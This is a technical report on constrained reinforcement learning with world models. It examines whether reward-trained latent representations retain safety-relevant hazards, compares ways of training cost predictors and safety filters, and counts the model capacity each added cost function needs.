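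An encoder trained on reward can discard observation-level detail. The survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cites MuZero and its successor EfficientZero as evidence that control can succeed without that detail. Whether these models discard information about a hazard depends on how the hazard affects reward.

In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this condition precise for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic objective. The "cost" in their title is the objective the agent minimizes, so it corresponds to reward in this report, not to constraint cost. Their method learns an encoder by predicting the sum of this objective over several steps, without predicting observations. They prove that, with enough data, it finds a nearly optimal encoder and controller.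 The proof assumes "cost observability", which means that without noise or control, the objective becomes positive within a fixed number of steps from any nonzero state. Every direction of the state must therefore eventually affect the objective.

A motor that can overheat shows what the assumption requires. Let $p$ be a position error, $h$ the motor's heat above normal, and $p^2$ the objective at each step. Without control or noise, they change as follows:

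$$p_{t+1}=0.9\,p_t+c\,h_t,\qquad h_{t+1}=0.9\,h_t.$$

The objective at a single step does not depend on heat. But if $c=0.1$, the sum over two steps is $p^2+(0.9\,p+0.1\,h)^2$, which is positive whenever either quantity is nonzero. Predicting several steps can therefore make the encoder represent heat even though the objective has no explicit heat term. The signal is weak because one unit of heat alone adds 0.01 to the sum, while one unit of position error alone adds 1.81. If $c=0$, the sum is the same whether the motor is hot or cool, and the guarantee no longer applies.

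In the second part of the work, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the result to systems that run indefinitely and to a method closer to MuZero's, in which the model learns its dynamics by predicting the objective at future steps. They still assume that the objective reveals every direction of the state.

With $c=0$, an encoder could discard heat and still predict the objective perfectly. Because the heat here decays on its own, a finite safety margin could compensate for the missing information if the initial heat is bounded. If the heat instead grew by 10% per step and the safety margin fell in proportion, the reward-trained model would still predict the objective perfectly, but no certificate based on its latent state could exist.

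## Where should the safety signal enter training?

If the observations show a hazard but the encoder drops it, a designer can change the training so that the encoder keeps it. This usually takes data about harm, such as a cost for each recorded step or a label for actions that led to a failure. The main designs differ in what these data train:

| Design | What the safety data train | Can it keep a hazard that the world model's encoder would drop? |
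|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A cost predictor that reads the latent state of a finished world model | No |
| Joint | The predictor and the world model together | Yes, if the cost loss has enough influence |
| Separate | A second encoder or a critic beside the world model | Yes, but the planner's own model still lacks it |
| Reconstruction | Nothing, because the model learns to reproduce its observations | Often, if the hazard takes up enough of the observation |

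None of them can recover what the sensors missed. The difference between the frozen and joint designs lies in which parameters the cost loss can change. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the world model, including its encoder, and $\phi$ those of the cost predictor. The joint design minimizes

$$L_{\text{world}}(\theta)+\beta\,L_{\text{cost}}(\theta,\phi),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the cost loss. The frozen design minimizes $L_{\text{cost}}$ over $\phi$ alone, so safe and unsafe states that share a fiber before this training still share it afterwards. *AnySafe* (2025) is an example of the frozen design, since its safety filter learns inside the latent states of a pretrained world model. Kim and colleagues used the joint design and passed the loss of their failure classifier back through the whole world model. In their words, this ensures only "in theory" that the latent state can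 identify the constraint.

### A maze with a movable block

Mootz and colleagues compared the frozen, joint and separate designs in their November 2026 paper on the conservatism of latent safety filters. In their simulated task, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block sits in one of the maze's seven free cells. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes in a row, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses an action. Any contact with the block or a wall, whether during these pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards, makes the action a hazard. The data are 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 17% of the actions are hazards.

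The planner's world model learns to predict its next latent state and to reconstruct the agent's actions, the remedy that Toso, LeCun and colleagues proposed for lost unstable modes. The frozen design uses this model's 192-number latent state. The joint design trains another model of the same kind together with a label predictor, whose loss has a weight of one. The separate design adds a small convolutional network that learns only from the safety labels and the time the ball takes to brake. Its latent state has 20 numbers, four of which are the ball's position and velocity.

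#### Overlap

To compare the encoders, Mootz and colleagues needed a measure that works on recorded data. Two recorded transitions almost never have exactly the same latent state and action, so the data can't show directly which states share a fiber. Mootz and colleagues therefore sorted the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into nine ranges, which gives 900 cells of similar transitions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, it is

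$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must reject every cell with $b_j\ge 1$, including the $a_j$ safe transitions in that cell. It therefore rejects at least a share $D_0$ of all safe transitions. This bound can't be improved, because a filter that rejects only these cells rejects exactly that share.

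Suppose 100 safe transitions fall into three cells. The first holds 70 of them and no hazards, the second holds 25 and one hazard, and the third holds 5 and ten hazards. The overlap is 30%, and 25 points of that come from a single hazard, which makes overlap a harsh measure. The maze data average about 107 transitions per cell, so even a good encoder will have many cells with a stray hazard.

The result also depends on the size of the cells. With 200 clusters instead of 100, the overlap of the separate latent state falls from about 45% to 37%. If every transition had its own cell, every encoder would have zero overlap, so comparisons are meaningful only at the same resolution. The bound also doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell.

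#### What the filters did

The filters that Mootz and colleagues tested use trained classifiers. They calibrated each filter on 598 held-out hazards and set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score. A new hazard from the same distribution then has at most an 11 in 599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below it and passing.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each encoder had kept information about the block. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

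| | Frozen | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The frozen filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. It still met the 2% target because the target covers all hazards together, and most hazards involve walls and can be predicted from the ball's position alone. A designer who checked only the overall rate would not have noticed that the filter let through 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

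With the separate filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The frozen and joint filters had even fewer contacts because they often stopped the ball altogether. In episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached it nor touched anything 61% of the time with the frozen filter and 68% with the joint filter. The comparison is slightly uneven because the separate filter used a different classifier in this test, trained together with its encoder, which refused 19% of safe actions on the recorded data.

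#### How far the result carries

The safety information in a latent state only partly explains how well a classifier performs. When Mootz and colleagues gave their standard classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate latent state. The 20 numbers in that latent state can't contain more information about the scene than the full state does, but they seem to encode it in a form that a small classifier can use more easily.

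The experiment covers one environment and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the frozen and joint models once each and the separate encoder three times, and they tried only one loss weight for the joint model. The separate encoder also has a different architecture and an extra training target, the braking time, so its advantage may not come entirely from where the labels enter training. The guarantee on accepted hazards applies to random actions like those in the data, not to actions the planner chooses.

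The world model was not trained on reward either, so the test isn't direct evidence about value-equivalent models. Its encoder was trained to reconstruct actions, which mainly preserves information about what actions can influence. The ball's pushes can't move the block, so this training did little to make the encoder represent it. A reward-trained encoder might do better if the block often kept the ball from earning reward, but it might do just as badly if the block rarely did.

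The joint design's poor result is harder to explain, since its encoder did learn from the labels. The acceptance rates suggest that the block caused at most about one hazard in eight, so a label predictor could do well from position and velocity alone. The separate encoder learned about the block from the same labels, but it didn't also have to predict the next latent state. A larger weight on the cost loss might have made the difference between the two designs smaller.

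### How much weight does a cost loss need?

The problem gets worse as costly events become rarer. Suppose that one transition in 1,000 has a cost of 1 and the rest cost nothing. A predictor that ignores its input and always gives a probability of 0.001 has an average cross-entropy loss of

$$-\big(0.001\ln 0.001+0.999\ln 0.999\big)\approx 0.0079.$$

A perfect predictor has a loss of zero, so with $\beta=1$, learning to predict the hazard can lower the total loss by at most 0.0079 per transition. In the maze, where 17% of actions are hazards, the limit is 0.45. If recording the rare hazard raises the loss on the encoder's other predictions by more than 0.0079, the total loss is lower when the encoder ignores it. If costly events are independent, a training step on a batch of 1,024 transitions also has a 36% chance of including none.

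One remedy is to raise $\beta$. With $\beta=100$, ignoring the hazard adds 0.79 to the loss instead of 0.0079. The same prediction still minimizes the cost loss, so the predicted probabilities can remain correct, but the few examples with nonzero cost then produce large, noisy updates.

Another is to give only the costly transitions a weight $w$. This changes the best prediction for an event of true probability $p$ to

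$$p'=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With $w=999$, a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.5. A filter that sets its threshold on held-out hazards can use these scores unchanged, because the weighting preserves their order. A planner with a budget for expected cost would overestimate this cost by a factor of 500, so it must first convert each prediction $p'$ back to the original probability $p$, using $p=p'/(p'+w(1-p'))$.

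Sampling failed episodes more often during training has a similar effect, but it can also distort the learned dynamics. If an action causes a failure 1% of the time and half of the training examples of that action are failures, the world model will learn a failure rate of 50%. Weighting only the cost loss doesn't change the targets for the dynamics.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses balanced data of this kind to train robot-arm policies inside a video world model. For each group of tasks, a contact predictor learns from 750 trajectories with a collision and 750 without. On held-out data, it scored a step with contact higher than a step without 91% to 97% of the time. This measures ranking, which rebalancing preserves. It does not show that the predicted probabilities match real collision rates. On one task, removing the contact predictor lowered the rate of successful, collision-free runs from 48%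 to 38%.

*SafeDojo* also varied the predictor's input. When the predictor received the current latent state and the proposed actions, 48% of runs were successful and collision-free, compared with 36% when it received only the world model's predicted states. The test is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that learned dynamics can contribute more than the cost function to errors in predicted cost.

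A designer who can measure how close the agent came to a violation doesn't need to rely on labels of rare violations. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) trains a safety network to predict the distance to the nearest violation from the latent state. Every transition then provides information about safety, including those without a violation. The method assumes that each observation includes a measurement of this distance, which is realistic for obstacles that a range sensor can detect but not for hidden heat or wear.

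### Planning with predicted costs

A filter can check one action at a time, but a planner with a cost budget has to predict costs several steps ahead. The model that the planner searches must therefore represent the hazard, and the joint design is the natural way to ensure that it does.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost prediction to DreamerV3, a world model that reconstructs its observations. The training loss contains

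$$-\beta_o\ln O(o_t\mid s_t)-\beta_r\ln R(r_t\mid s_t)-\beta_c\ln C(c_t\mid s_t),$$

where $O$, $R$ and $C$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the observation, the reward and the cost, and $s_t$ is its latent state. All three weights are 1. This doesn't give the terms equal influence, because the likelihood of an image typically adds up contributions from thousands of pixel values, while the cost is a single number.

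At each step, SafeDreamer's planner samples several hundred action sequences and runs each one 15 steps ahead in the model. It scales each sequence's average predicted cost up to a whole episode and counts the sequence as safe if the result is below the cost limit. If enough sequences are safe, it keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences around the ones it kept and repeats the process, for six rounds in all. A faster version skips the search and trains a policy on the model's predictions, weighting cost by a multiplier that adjusts during training.

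On five image-based navigation tasks, the faster version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, at 94% lower cost. In a car-racing game where every step with a skidding wheel costs 1, it had an average cost of 0.04 per episode and a reward of 763. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a cost of 580 and a reward of 775. The cost limit for the image-based tasks was 2, not 0, because the model predicted small costs even in safe states, and with a limit of 0 the planner might have rejected every plan.

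These results show that joint training can support safe planning from images, but they don't show how much of the success is due to the cost loss. The ablations Huang and colleagues discuss concern the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state, which both had a large effect on the agent's ability to reduce cost. In tasks with sensor readings instead of images, SafeDreamer planned using costs calculated from the reconstructed observations rather than its cost predictor.

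SPOWL, the value-equivalent model from *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, is closer to the models this report is about. It adds two losses to TD-MPC2, one for the cost of each step and one for cost value. Its planner looks only three steps ahead, so training on step costs alone would give it little information about hazards that develop more slowly. When the planner used only the costs predicted within those three steps, it needed very low cost limits to stay safe, and these reduced its reward.

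SPOWL learns several estimates of cost value and combines them to form the training targets for its cost-value loss. In the experiments, taking the lowest estimate made the model too optimistic and led to dangerous violations, while taking the highest led to excessive caution, so the final version uses the average.

### Reconstruction and the hazards it misses

Reconstructing observations requires no safety labels and can preserve hazards that nobody thought to label. But a hazard can be too small to affect the loss much, just as a costly event can be too rare. If all pixels are equally hard to predict, a warning light that covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image contributes about 0.1% of the average pixel error, so the model can omit the light and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly.

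For this reason, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, added a term to their loss for the largest error at any single pixel, so that the model could not do well by getting only the easy parts of the image right.

They also trained MuZero in the usual way, without reconstruction, on two video games, then trained a decoder to turn its latent states back into images without letting the decoder change those states. Some characters and enemies were missing or blurred in the decoded images. In one game, the latent state recorded the player's character precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. A version of MuZero that also trained on reconstruction retained more of these details and could predict the character's position over several steps.

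The comparison is visual and covers only two games, and a weak decoder could also make an object look blurred. Still, the position of the player's character affects the score, so a reward-trained model may fail to represent even things that affect reward. Value equivalence theory describes what a model can omit once its reward values are right, but a real model may not get those values right.

SafeDreamer depended heavily on its reconstruction loss, but adding a reconstruction decoder to SPOWL did not improve safety and clearly lowered reward. The difference may come from their inputs. SPOWL receives a short list of sensor readings that already includes distances to obstacles, and its cost losses train the encoder to use them. SafeDreamer has to find the obstacles in images, which contain much more information for an encoder to discard.

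### A critic trained in a better simulator

A separate safety component can also correct a planner whose dynamics model is wrong. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) combines a Monte Carlo tree search in a fast, rough simulator with a safety critic trained in advance in a more accurate one. The critic estimates the cost still to come after an action. When the search reaches a new state, it drops any action that would take the estimated total cost over the budget. SOOPER applies the same test to each action it is about to take, while C-MCTS applies it to every branch of the search. To teach the critic about states near the limit, Parthasarathy and colleagues collected training data with many different penalties on cost, which produced both reckless and cautious behavior.

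C-MCTS was tested on a grid where wind in the top row pushes the agent down with probability 0.3, sometimes onto an unsafe square. The planner's simulator has no wind, like the robot model in which nothing ever overheats. The critic's simulator has wind with probability 0.25. An earlier constrained tree search, which estimates costs in the planner's own simulator, often took the windy route and violated the constraint. C-MCTS avoided that route and had no violations. In a second task, where a rover incurs a cost for each measurement of a rock, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with about 1,000 search iterations, while the earlier method earned 9.8 with about a million.

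C-MCTS is less cautious about unfamiliar actions than UNISafe, which treats them as failures. Its critic consists of several networks, and if their estimates for an action differ too much, the search ignores those estimates and keeps the action. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a low threshold for disagreement, the search ignored most of the estimates and the agent exceeded its cost limit. The agent stayed within the cost limit when the threshold was higher.

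This approach would not carry over directly to a planner that searches latent states. In the windy grid, the rough simulator still gives the critic the agent's square, which determines whether there is wind. If an encoder has dropped the hazard, the states deeper in the search tree don't contain it, and a critic can't recover it from them. A separate encoder could still assess the first action from the real observation, as in the maze, but it would need its own dynamics model to assess later ones.

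### Tests of reward-only models

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* warns that value-equivalent models may keep enough information for a task but not enough for safety. A direct test would be to train a MuZero-style or TD-MPC2-style model with and without a cost loss and compare the errors in its predicted costs. A limited search found no published experiment that makes this comparison.

The closest is the comparison between SPOWL and TD-MPC2, which has no cost loss:

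| Task | SPOWL: reward | SPOWL: cost | TD-MPC2: reward | TD-MPC2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, fewer obstacles | 26.9 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.7 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| Car | 31.3 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |

These figures are per-episode totals that measure behavior rather than prediction. TD-MPC2 does nothing to avoid cost, so it would hit obstacles even if its latent state recorded every obstacle. The decoded MuZero images do show what a reward-trained model retains, but they include no measurement of cost.

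A direct test could freeze a reward-only model, fit a cost predictor to its latent states, and compare it with a model of the same size trained with a cost loss. The test policies should include some that respond to the hazard and some that did not collect the data, because matching values for the data-collecting policy alone leaves most of the dynamics unconstrained. It would also help to measure the cost error separately on latent states encoded from real observations and on states the model has rolled forward. If only the rolled-forward states give wrong costs, the encoder has kept the information about the hazard but the dynamics model has lost it. In that case, the encoder would not need replacing, and the cost loss should apply to the model's predictions several steps ahead.

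## How much model capacity does each added cost function take?

In a finite problem, matching one more function takes about one extra number for each state and action. That is much less than a complete model needs, but a planner with a cost budget may need to match many functions.

### Counting the freedom that remains

Grimm and colleagues derived a count in their 2020 paper by assuming that the model has the same states as the environment and the correct reward function, so only its transition probabilities are undetermined. For a constrained problem, we also assume that the model has the correct cost functions and that the designer has fixed the list of functions the model must match.

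Let there be $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. Take $k$ linearly independent functions and $m$ policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state, such as one policy for each action that always takes that action. By Proposition 2 of the paper, the set of transition models that are value-equivalent to the environment has dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

The dimension is the number of values that a designer could still choose freely. A table of transition probabilities has $|S|^2|A|$ entries. Value equivalence imposes one linear equation for each state $s$, policy $\pi$ and function $v$:

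$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}\big[\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,v(s')=0.$$

There are $|S|mk$ such equations. They are independent because the policies and functions are, so each one removes one degree of freedom.

With 100 states, 4 actions and one policy per action, the bound is $40{,}000-400k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of value functions the model must match. Matching one reward value function lowers the bound to 39,600, and adding one cost value function lowers it to 39,200. Each function removes 400 degrees of freedom, one for each state-action pair. At $k=100$ the bound is zero and only the true model remains.

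The bound is slightly loose because the probabilities for each state and action must also add up to 1. This leaves 39,600 free numbers at the start, so 99 functions are enough to determine the model if no combination of them is constant. Probabilities also can't be negative, which can rule out more models. If an action always leads to the one state with the highest value, the model must predict that state with certainty, because any other prediction would lower the average value.

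The number of policies matters as much as the number of functions. With a single policy, each function removes 100 degrees of freedom, and 100 functions still leave up to 30,000. A loss that constrains values only for the policy that collected the data therefore leaves most of the dynamics undetermined, however many cost functions the designer adds.

### How few next states are enough

A related argument shows how small a value-equivalent model can be. For one state and action, each possible next state can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its values under the $k$ functions. The model must match the average of these points, weighted by their transition probabilities. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $k$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of them, so the model can match it with at most $k+1$ next states. *A Randomized Algorithm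 to Reduce the Support of Discrete Measures* (Cosentino, Oberhauser and Abate, 2020) states the theorem for probability distributions and gives an algorithm for finding the smaller distribution.

A model that matches one reward value function therefore needs at most two possible next states for each state and action. Adding one cost value function raises this to three, whereas the environment may have up to 100. In the following example, an action has five equally likely outcomes:

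| Next state | Reward value | Cost value | Environment | Two-state model | Three-state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| D | 6 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| E | 8 | 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| **Average reward value** | | | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average cost value** | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two-state model matches the reward but predicts no cost. A two-state model that used A and E instead would predict a cost of 2.5. The three-state model matches both the average reward and the average cost, although it leaves out two of the five outcomes.

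Across all 400 state-action pairs, the two-state construction has 400 free probabilities, the three-state construction has 800, and a complete model has 39,600. The small models must also record which next states they use. A neural network doesn't store its predictions in a table, so these figures are only a guide to how large it has to be. They also depend on the list of cost functions. The three-state model is not guaranteed to preserve a cost that the designer left out, which matters when the constraints are not known in advance.

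### When a model is too small for both

A model with too little capacity may be unable to preserve both reward and cost. We can show this by adding a cost to an example from the supplement to the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues. From state 1, the agent can move to state 1, 2 or 3, and from states 2 and 3 it always returns to state 1. Each move into state 1 earns a reward of 1. The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, which differ only in state 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ for each action. From state 1, it predicts state 2 with probability $\theta$ and states 1 and 3 with probability $(1-\theta)/2$ each. The added cost is 1 for each visit to state 2.

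| | $a$: to state 1 | $a$: to state 2 (cost) | $b$: to state 1 | $b$: to state 2 (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Value equivalence, reward only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reward and cost, equal weight | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The maximum-likelihood model predicts the cost correctly but ranks $b$ above $a$, even though $b$ yields less reward. The model trained on reward correctly ranks $a$ above $b$, but only because it predicts that $a$ never leads to the costly state. The model in the last row minimizes the sum of the squared errors in the two probabilities. It ranks $b$ above $a$ and still underestimates the cost of $a$ by 30%.

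A second parameter per action would solve the problem, but with only three states, two parameters per action already make up the complete model. A cost loss can thus fail because the model has too few parameters to fit another function. In that case, raising the loss's weight only moves the error from cost to reward.

### How the list of functions grows

The count so far assumes a fixed list of functions, but every policy has its own cost value function. Proper value equivalence limits the number of equations by comparing each policy only on that policy's own value function. With 100 states, it requires 100 equations per policy for reward and 100 more for each cost.

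A planner that improves its policy step by step compares all the actions by averaging the current policy's values over the next states. To make the same comparisons as it would with the true dynamics, it needs the right average for all four actions in every state, which raises the requirement to 400 equations per function. Fifty policies have 50 reward value functions and 50 cost value functions. If these 100 functions are linearly independent, only the true model matches them all, and value equivalence no longer saves any capacity.

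A planner that adjusts a penalty multiplier $\lambda$ may need to evaluate many policies. For any one policy, changing the multiplier adds nothing to the list of value functions, because $v_\pi-\lambda v^c_\pi$ is a linear combination of two functions already on it. But a new multiplier can make a different policy the best one, which adds that policy's two value functions. For the one-step robot, the best policy changes only once, from "always fast" to "always slow" at $\lambda=0.2$, but in larger problems it can change many times.

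An added constraint takes no extra capacity if its cost function is a linear combination of cost functions that the model already matches. Values are linear in the cost function, so the new values are the same combination of the old ones, and by the span condition the model gets them right. Suppose the factory with the carbon budget must also limit soot, and a unit made with dirty energy emits six times as much soot as a unit made with clean energy. Carbon emissions have the same ratio, 3 tons to half a ton, so the soot limit takes no extra capacity. If clean energy emitted no soot, the ratio would differ and the limit could require another function.

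#### The minimum for a single budget

For one known budget $q$, matching two functions can be enough to keep the right policy optimal. Let $\mu$ be an optimal policy for the constrained problem. If some policy stays strictly below the budget, there is a multiplier $\lambda$ at which $\mu$ also maximizes reward value minus $\lambda$ times cost value. We can choose $\mu$ so that it maximizes this difference from every state, including states it never reaches.

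Suppose the model gives the right averages of $v_\mu$ and $v^c_\mu$ after every action in every state. It then also gives the right average of $w=v_\mu-\lambda v^c_\mu$. Since $w$ solves the true optimality equation for the combined value, it solves the model's equation too, so no policy has a higher combined value in the model. Any policy $\pi$ that is within budget in the model therefore satisfies

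$$\tilde v_\pi(s_0)\;\le\;w(s_0)+\lambda\,\tilde v^c_\pi(s_0)\;\le\;w(s_0)+\lambda q\;=\;v_\mu(s_0).$$

The last step holds because $\mu$ uses the whole budget unless $\lambda$ is zero. No policy within budget beats $\mu$ in the model, so $\mu$ is also optimal in the model. By the same argument, an unconstrained problem needs only its optimal value function. In this sense, a budget adds one function, or 400 numbers in the 100-state problem.

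This minimum is hard to reach in practice. The designer doesn't know $\mu$ before solving the problem, and changing the budget usually changes the optimal policy. Another policy could also tie with $\mu$ in the model but exceed the budget in the environment. Joint equivalence avoids these difficulties, but it requires the model to match the value functions of every policy.

### Experiments with limited rank

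In the experiments described at the start of this report, Grimm and colleagues capped the rank of each action's transition matrix by writing it as a product

$$\tilde P_a=D_aK_a,$$

where the rows of $K_a$ are $\rho$ next-state distributions and each row of $D_a$ gives the weights for mixing them. All states must therefore share the same $\rho$ distributions. In principle, $\rho=2$ is enough to match any single function, because every average lies between the function's lowest and highest values, so the model can always move to one of those two states. For reward and one cost, three shared states are enough if the triangle they form contains all the pairs of averages.

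Grimm and colleagues collected a million transitions in each environment and varied both the cap and the set of functions:

| | Four rooms | Catch | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 68 | 250 | Continuous |
| Actions | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rank caps | 18 to 68 | 20 to 250 | 2 to 16 |
| Value functions of random policies | 3 to 40 | 3 to 40 | Not used |
| Other functions | 10 to 60 clusters of states | 20 to 250 clusters of states | Random neural networks |

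For cart and pole, the rank cap applied to a neural network's weight matrices. In the main comparisons on four rooms and catch, value-equivalent models kept their advantage over maximum-likelihood models when both the rank and the number of functions varied. These comparisons used the value functions of random policies and averaged results over 30 runs.

Choosing a small set of functions can be difficult. On the cart-pole task, Grimm and colleagues needed many random networks for reasonable performance. They solved this by drawing five new networks for every training update, so that the model was trained on many functions over time without having to store them. Using more networks per update made the results less variable.

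The 2020 experiments measured only reward. Adding a cost value function for each policy would double the number of functions, from 40 to 80 at the upper end. For four rooms, that could exceed the 67 needed to determine a model with 68 states, so a low-rank model would have to fit some functions less accurately. Catch has 250 states, so 80 functions would not be enough to determine its model. The capacity each cost function takes should therefore depend on how much the reward functions already use, but measuring it would require repeating the experiments with costs.

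### Counting capacity in bits

Counting free numbers allows for no error. A planner can usually tolerate small errors, and rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, measures how much information that tolerance saves. The rate is the number of bits a compressed description keeps, and the distortion measures the damage from what it leaves out.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply the theory to value equivalence. Their agent is uncertain about the environment $M$ and tries to learn a simpler model $\tilde M$ in its place. The distortion is the largest squared error in any Bellman update on the designer's list:

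$$d(M,\tilde M)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;v\in\mathcal V,\;s}\big|\mathcal T_\pi v(s)-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v(s)\big|^2.$$

The smallest number of bits that keeps the expected distortion at or below $D$ is

$$R(D)=\min_{\tilde M}\; I(M;\tilde M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[d(M,\tilde M)\big]\le D,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $\tilde M$ contains about $M$. At $D=0$ the model must be exactly value-equivalent. As $D$ grows, it can leave out more of the environment.

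Arumugam and Van Roy prove that adding policies or functions to the list never lowers the number of bits required. If the model has the correct reward and cost functions, a designer can include cost error in the distortion by adding the cost value functions to $\mathcal V$. This may raise the number of bits required, but not if the information kept for reward already determines the cost values closely enough.

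Adding a budget can increase the information the one-step robot needs. Suppose that the probability $p$ of overheating after "fast" is 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely. Without a budget, the robot should always choose "fast", so it needs no information about heat. With a budget of 0.1, it should choose "fast" with probability $0.1/p$, which is 80%, 40%, 20% or 10%, respectively. Distinguishing the four cases takes 2 bits.

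| Bits kept | What the model records | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The exact probability | 0 |
| 1 | Whether the probability is above 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| 0 | Nothing | 0.0275 |

In the last two rows, the robot assumes the highest probability consistent with its record, so it always stays within budget. If it kept no information and assumed the average probability of 0.47, it would choose "fast" 21% of the time and exceed the budget in two of the four cases. Expected distortion can still be low when this happens, because it is an average over the possible environments. A designer who wants the budget to hold in every case has to limit the worst underestimate of cost.

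#### What a limited model leaves out

In another example by Arumugam and Van Roy, an agent acts in many small environments at once, and no step in the $n$th one earns more than $1/n$. An agent with little capacity should learn the first few and ignore the rest. If a hazard is in the 50th, where no reward exceeds 0.02, a model compressed for reward would drop that environment early, however severe the harm. Including cost error in the distortion would keep it in the model. Because reward and cost have different units, the designer should also set a separate tolerance for each.

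For an agent that can retain $R$ bits, Arumugam and Van Roy bound the expected reward lost over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps by

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R}+2KH\sqrt{D(R)},$$

where $D(R)$ is the lowest distortion possible with $R$ bits, and $\bar\Gamma$ limits the squared loss per bit learned. The first term is the price of learning the simpler model. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its share per episode shrinks. The second term is the lasting price of limited capacity. With ten steps per episode and a distortion of 0.0001, it is 0.2 per episode. The result assumes that a finite $\bar\Gamma$ exists, and the paper leaves open how to run the algorithm in large problems. It also limits only lost reward, so a constrained agent would need a separate bound on cost.

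#### Recent work on compression

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses rate-distortion theory to group state-action pairs in small problems. The distortion between two pairs is the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their next-state distributions. The agent starts planning with coarse groups and switches to finer ones when its remaining planning error falls to the size of the error caused by the grouping.

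Rosas recorded how much information the agent retained when it first found an optimal policy:

| Task | Pairs of states and actions | Effective share retained | Bits saved per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 32% | 1.7 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Key and door | 1,165 | 13% | 2.9 |

In four rooms, the saving came mostly from the agent merging states. In the taxi task, it came mostly from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few situations. In another test, on networks of computers that can fail, larger networks needed a smaller share of the information to reach 99% of the best return.

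These results all concern reward. The agent kept less information than exact equivalence requires because it could tolerate value errors that did not change the best policy. Those errors may matter once there is a cost budget. To protect cost values, the distortion must include differences in cost, as bisimulation does. The weight on cost would then determine how early the groups separate safe and costly pairs that earn the same reward. If the weight is too low, an agent that acts while its groups are still coarse could encounter the hazard before its model represents it.

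*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) defines distortion even more narrowly, as the loss from choosing a worse action. A compressed description then avoids any loss if it preserves which action is best. A constrained problem can require more. For example, the robot with four possible overheating probabilities uses the same two actions in every case, but needs 2 bits to decide how often to take the risk.

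### Data for rare hazards

More capacity doesn't help if the data contain too few examples of the hazard. In the maze with the movable block, a safety latent state of 20 numbers was large enough to represent the hazard, but the training data included tens of thousands of hazardous actions. A rare hazard takes far more data to measure than a common one, even though representing it takes no more numbers.

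Suppose an action causes a failure with probability $p$, and a designer estimates $p$ from $n$ independent trials. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For this to be 10% of $p$,

$$n=\frac{1-p}{0.01\,p}.$$

At $p=0.001$ this is 99,900 trials, in which the designer would expect about 100 failures. At $p=0.5$, 100 trials are enough. Halving the error takes four times as many trials in either case.

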